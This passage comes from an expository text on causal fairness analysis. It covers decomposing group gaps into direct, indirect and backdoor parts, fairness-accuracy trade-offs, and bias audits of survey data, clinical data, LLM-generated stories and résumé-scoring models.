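A designer who judges that a common cause should not affect predictions has to remove it separately. In the linear example, M − A still contains 2C. The designer can subtract 2C, which leaves only the noise in M, or subtract the best guess at 2C based on A, which is A itself. The second option produces M − 2A again, the prediction with a total effect of −1. This prediction is a mistake if the designer wants zero total effect, but a designer who wants parity may choose it deliberately because it works like a preference that compensates a group for its disadvantages.

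Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, extend the penalty method to cover all the parts of the gap. To remove everything, they minimise:

prediction error + λ × [(direct effect)² + (indirect effect)² + Exp-SE(0)² + Exp-SE(1)²]

The last two terms are the experimental spurious effects, the differences between setting A to each value and observing A at that value. If the designer wants to keep a part, the penalty instead applies to any difference in that part between the prediction and the true outcome. This follows the rule for business necessity in Plečko and Bareinboim's earlier work.

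The program chooses λ by repeatedly halving a range of values. It trains a network with the λ in the middle of the range and tests on separate data whether any part differs significantly from its target. If so, it continues with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. With a small test set, the program may miss a real violation and settle on a λ that is too low.

### The cost in accuracy

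Plečko and Bareinboim use their method to measure how much each kind of removal reduces accuracy. The loss depends on what the designer has already removed. If a feature carries both an indirect effect and backdoor dependence, removing one may make the feature nearly useless, and removing the other may then reduce accuracy only a little. They therefore average the loss from each removal over all six possible orders.

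For two datasets, the measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| | Direct | Indirect | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data, race: accuracy lost | Negligible | About 12% | 6% |
| COMPAS data, race: reduction in the gap | Not given | 5 points | 3 points |
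| Credit card defaults, gender: accuracy lost | Not distinguishable from zero | 5% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Credit card defaults, gender: reduction in the gap | Not distinguishable from zero | 1.5 points | Not distinguishable from zero |

In a third dataset, on the salaries of US government employees, removing the indirect effect of gender again reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect reduced the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost.

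Removing the indirect effect probably hurts predictive performance so much because the mediators include the most informative features, such as prior offences in the COMPAS data and financial history in the credit data. The backdoor part in these examples runs through only a few demographic variables, such as age. The losses could be very different for an attribute like religion, where the common causes may be the best predictors available.

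These figures may also overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring zero total effect, because the method requires the direct and indirect effects to be zero separately. In a version of the paper's linear example, M = A + U, the outcome is M plus noise, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U has a variance of 1. The prediction M − A + 0.5 has zero total effect and adds 0.25 to the squared error. The method rules it out because it has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +1. A linear prediction with neither effect cannot use A or M, so it must be a constant, and the best constant adds 1.25, five times as much.

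Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They acknowledge that other researchers have found little or no conflict, but point out that those studies often use separation as the fairness criterion. A perfect prediction always satisfies separation but may not have zero total effect.

In the paper's scenario for the COMPAS data, the analysts propose to remove the direct and backdoor parts and keep the indirect one, which preserves most of the accuracy. Zero total effect instead permits the backdoor part, which can be removed with less loss of accuracy, and prohibits the indirect effect unless a direct effect cancels it.

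## What audits of real data and language models found

An auditor has to name the common causes before splitting a gap in real data into causal and backdoor parts. Auditors studying race mostly choose age and sex, and those studying sex mostly choose age and race.

Analyses of the COMPAS data differed in how they explained the racial gap. Plečko and Bareinboim treated age and gender as the common causes and included criminal records among the mediators. They found that removing the indirect part narrowed the gap more than removing the backdoor part. In the study that used partial identification, the backdoor part accounted for essentially the whole gap.

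The studies define the groups differently, but they disagree mainly about whether race can influence a criminal record. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, it can, and the partial identification study should have included a directed path from race to the score.

Age and race are associated because migration and birth rates have changed the makeup of the population, so younger Americans are less often white than older ones. The dashed arrow in the standard fairness model represents this shared history. Age is an unusual common cause, because neither age nor race affects the other.

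Selection can produce the same association between race and age. Surveys include only people who are still alive, so a group whose members die earlier will look younger. The COMPAS data include only people who were arrested. If discrimination shortens lives or leads to arrests, race helps produce the age difference, yet the analysis assigns that difference to the backdoor part.

### Three national surveys

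*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) breaks down gaps between groups in three US surveys from 2023, using a sample of 8,192 people from each. It compares Black or Hispanic people with white people in the race comparisons, and employed women with employed men in the pay comparison.

| Outcome | Attribute | Common causes | Mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use in the past month | Race | Age, sex | Education, income |
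| Diabetes | Race | Age, sex | Education, income, body mass index, exercise |
| Pay below $50,000 | Sex | Age, race, region | Education, working hours, type of employer |

The results, in percentage points with 95 percent margins of error, are below. The gap is the sum of the three parts.

| Outcome | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use | −1.8 | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
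| Diabetes | 3.2 | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Low pay | 11.2 | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The direct and indirect parts add up to the effect of changing the attribute among white people or among men. Their sum equals the total effect only if the average effect is the same in both groups.

For diabetes, the backdoor part offsets most of the causal part. Black and Hispanic respondents are younger on average, and young people seldom have diabetes. Among people of the same age and sex, the difference is 8.4 points instead of 3.2, so anyone who looked only at the raw gap would greatly underestimate the disadvantage. Age also offsets half of the causal part for marijuana use, which is −3.6 points.

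The backdoor part for low pay is close to zero, as we would expect if sex is almost a root. But with the margin of error, it could be anywhere from −2.2 to 3.2 points. The sample also contains only employed people, so selection could have contributed to the estimate.

These gaps are in outcomes, and a designer can choose which parts of them a prediction reproduces. If a clinic removed both causal parts from a diabetes score and kept age, the score would have zero total effect. Although Black and Hispanic patients have diabetes more often than white patients, their average scores would then be lower because they are younger. If the clinic used the score to decide whom to screen, it would miss more of their cases.

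### If a common cause is missing

Plečko's graph for diabetes has no variable for childhood circumstances. Suppose growing up poor raises the risk of diabetes by 10 percentage points in either group, and that 40 percent of Black and Hispanic respondents grew up poor, compared with 20 percent of white respondents, whatever their age and sex. An analyst who added childhood poverty to the common causes would move 0.2 × 10 = 2 points from the causal part to the backdoor part:

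Before: 3.2 = 8.4 − 5.2  
After: 3.2 = 6.4 − 3.2

Childhood poverty could explain the whole causal part only if the groups' childhood poverty rates differed by 84 percentage points, or by 42 points if poverty raised the risk twice as much as assumed. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Researchers who hold that race precedes social position would keep the 2 points in the causal part because they regard childhood poverty as a mediator.

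### If a mediator is in the wrong group

FairMind, the tool that Berarducci and colleagues built, relies on the user to sort the variables. With relationship status and native country as common causes in the Adult census data, it split the gap in low income between women and men as follows:

| Part | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Observed gap | 17.36 |
| Total effect | 0.53 |
| Backdoor part through relationship status | 16.85 |
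| Backdoor part through native country | −0.02 |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is "no substantial discrimination". But in the same paper's example on race, they treat relationship status as a mediator. If we did the same for sex, native country would be the only common cause left. It contributes almost nothing here, so the total effect would probably be close to the full gap of 17 points.

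The data also has an overlap problem, because almost no women are recorded as husbands. There is therefore little evidence of what a female husband would earn. When a combination has no records, FairMind adds one imaginary person for each possible outcome, which gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability of one half.

To see the consequence, imagine a population of 500 husbands and 500 wives in which 50 percent of the husbands and 80 percent of the wives have low incomes. The tool would compute:

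Everyone female: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65  
Everyone male: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.50

It would give a total effect of 15 points and a backdoor part of 15 points, even if sex caused the entire 30-point gap. This split comes from the invented rate of 50 percent for female husbands and male wives. I would therefore put little weight on the near-zero total effect in the Adult data, regardless of whether relationship status is a mediator.

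The race example shows that total effects can also mislead when they are averaged. Berarducci and colleagues compare each of two racial categories, African-American and Indigenous, with three others. The six total effects on income range from −12.6 to 9.5 percentage points, but their average is only 0.6, so an auditor who reported only the average would miss these differences.

FairMind then passes its numbers to a language model, which writes a report for non-specialists and must state whether a gap is mainly direct, indirect or spurious. This is safer than giving the model the raw data, which led a language model to miscalculate the total effect in a test with 395 pupils. But a correct calculation does not help if the user has put a variable in the wrong group, and a fluent report may make the mistake harder to notice.

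### A small clinical sample

*FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) studies sex and death among 299 heart-failure patients, with age as the common cause and clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, among the mediators. The gap in death rates between the sexes is −1.2 percentage points. The direct part (−4.8) and the indirect part (4.7) almost cancel, so the backdoor part (−1.2) accounts for nearly all of the gap.

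If the estimates are taken at face value, the whole gap is backdoor dependence, but the standard deviation of that part is 5.6 points, so the sample is too small to determine even its sign.

The direct and indirect parts have much smaller standard deviations, 0.3 and 0.7 points, but these don't account for mistakes in the graph. Nagesh and colleagues treat the length of follow-up as a mediator. Follow-up ends when a patient dies, so holding its length fixed means comparing patients partly by when they died, which can distort both parts.

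### Stories written by language models

A language model that writes about people has to invent details about them, and those details can differ by race or sex. Plečko measures the differences in four steps:

1. Take some facts, such as race, sex and age, from a survey record.
2. Ask a language model for a short story that includes these facts and fills in others, such as education, income and marijuana use.
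3. Have a second model read the story and record the details.
4. Split the gap in the resulting records in the same way as in the survey.

A person checked 140 of the details and agreed with the second model on 96.4 percent of those the stories made clear. Plečko tested ten models that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

Two of them produced gaps opposite to those in the surveys:

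| | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | 10.6 | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B | −9.7 | −1.8 ± 1.6 | −6.3 ± 1.5 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |

Black and Hispanic people use marijuana slightly less often than white people, but in Gemma's stories they use it much more often. The direct part reflects a racial stereotype, but the larger backdoor part has a different explanation. Each character's race, age and sex came from the survey, so race is associated with age and sex exactly as in the real sample. The backdoor part can therefore have grown from 1.8 to 6.7 points only because marijuana use depends more strongly on age or sex in the stories than in reality. The stories probably overstate how often young people use marijuana, which affects the groups unequally because one is younger.

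A developer who tested only for causal effects would find 3.9 points and miss the other 6.7. Correcting the racial stereotype would not remove those 6.7 points, but giving the model accurate information about age might.

Qwen had to generate every detail, including race and age. Its Black and Hispanic characters have diabetes less often than its white ones, mainly because of the education, income, weight and exercise habits it gives them. The backdoor part, which lowers the minority group's diabetes rate in the real data, is not distinguishable from zero in Qwen's output.

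### Removing the parts from generated stories

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with four other models, using the same three surveys and a simulated population whose equations they knew. When given an ordinary prompt, the models got the backdoor part for marijuana use, diabetes and pay wrong by an average of 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model. These errors were about as large as the true backdoor parts, which average 3.0 points in size.

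Their remedy is to take the decisions away from the model. A program fits the survey data, removes the parts of the gap that the user has selected, and draws a complete record from the altered population. The language model only turns this record into a story. When the user removed everything, the average sizes changed as follows:

| | In the population | In the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |
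| Direct part | 6.82 | 0.40 |
| Indirect part | 2.62 | 0.20 |
| Backdoor part | 2.98 | 0.07 |

The parts add up to almost twice the gap because these averages use absolute values, whereas parts with opposite signs offset one another in the population.

The method works well for producing fictional people, such as test data for a benefits office. It does not make the models' own judgements fairer, because the program has already chosen every relevant detail. At least 98.7 percent of the details it chose remained unchanged.

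A user who wants only zero total effect can remove the direct and indirect parts and keep the backdoor part. But the method treats the common causes as a single block, so it cannot keep the backdoor effect through age while removing the one through region.

One result also shows the danger of weak overlap. In some tests, the models received a person's age and other details and had to supply race or sex. When Gemma 4 31B did this with population percentages in its prompt, its average error in the gap for one set of outcomes was 1,076 percentage points, even though no real gap can exceed 100. Okanović and colleagues attribute this to one survey, whose estimate was unstable because almost all characters with certain details belonged to the same group.

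### How large the backdoor part is

The backdoor part has no typical size. The next table gives it as a share of the observed gap. A negative share means the backdoor part narrows the gap.

| Audit | Share of the gap | Sign compared with the causal part |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes by race, survey | −163% | Opposite |
| Marijuana use by race, survey | −100% | Opposite |
| Low pay by sex, simulated population | −47% | Opposite |
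| Low pay by sex, survey | 4% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Low income by sex, Adult, education as a common cause | At most about 16% | Same |
| Low income by sex, Adult, relationship status as a common cause | 97% | Same |
| Marijuana use by race, Gemma's stories | 63% | Same |
| Diabetes by race, Qwen's stories | 16% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Deaths by sex, heart-failure patients | 96% | Not distinguishable from zero |

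Results from the three audits of low pay or income by sex in real data range from 4 to 97 percent. The data come from different decades, but the 97 percent figure appears only when relationship status is treated as a common cause, so the choice of causal graph can affect the result more than the choice of dataset.

Okanović and colleagues wrote the equations for the simulated population, so the true effect is known. Women in this population tend to be older than men, and older people earn more. Being female would raise men's chance of low pay by 13.6 percentage points, but the age difference offsets 4.3 points, leaving a raw gap of 9.3 points between women and men. An auditor who relied on the raw gap would underestimate the effect by about a third.

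### Résumé screening

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply the same ideas to models that score job applicants from 0 to 100. The score is a prediction R, so this audit is closer to a direct test of the criterion. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using population statistics for age, sex, race, state, education, experience and names. When the attribute is sex, the common causes are age and race, and the mediators are qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and address).

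Four models read the résumés as text, and four read them as images, with and without a photograph. This gave 60 comparisons of men with women and 60 of white with non-white applicants. The 95 percent interval for the total effect excludes zero in 52 of the comparisons by sex, but the effect is larger than one point out of 100 in only 13. Some effects favour men and others women. With thousands of résumés per occupation, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, so whether a model passes the audit depends largely on how large an effect the auditor tolerates.

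When the model InternVL2 scored construction labourers, being male raised the score by 0.07 points without a photograph and by 7.2 points with one.

In 6 of the 120 comparisons, the total effect was indistinguishable from zero while the direct and indirect effects cancelled. GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers are an example:

| Effect of being male | Points |
|---|---|
| Through qualifications | 1.63 |
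| Through name and address | −0.78 |
| Direct | −0.88 |
| Total | −0.03 |

Although these scores pass a test for zero total effect, an employer who accepts differences caused by qualifications but not by names would still object to them.

The direct effects should be interpreted cautiously. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 comparisons in which the résumés did not state the attribute or include a photograph, and they conclude that the models infer the attribute from details such as names. But an inference from a name belongs to the path through names, not to a direct path. The analysis sorts first names into a few broad categories, such as "male-typical" and "neutral", so it counts any information that a particular name adds beyond its category as part of the direct effect. The total effect does not have this problem, because estimating it requires adjusting only for the common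 causes.

Yu and colleagues do not report the observed gaps or their backdoor parts, and they treat a zero total effect as equivalent to equal outcomes. The two can differ here because each sample contains only people who already work in the occupation, and men and women may enter it at different ages. Suppose the male nurses are three years older than the female nurses on average, and each extra year adds 0.3 points to the score through longer work experience. Men would then score 0.9 points higher even if the total effect of sex were zero, a larger gap than most of the total effects in the study.
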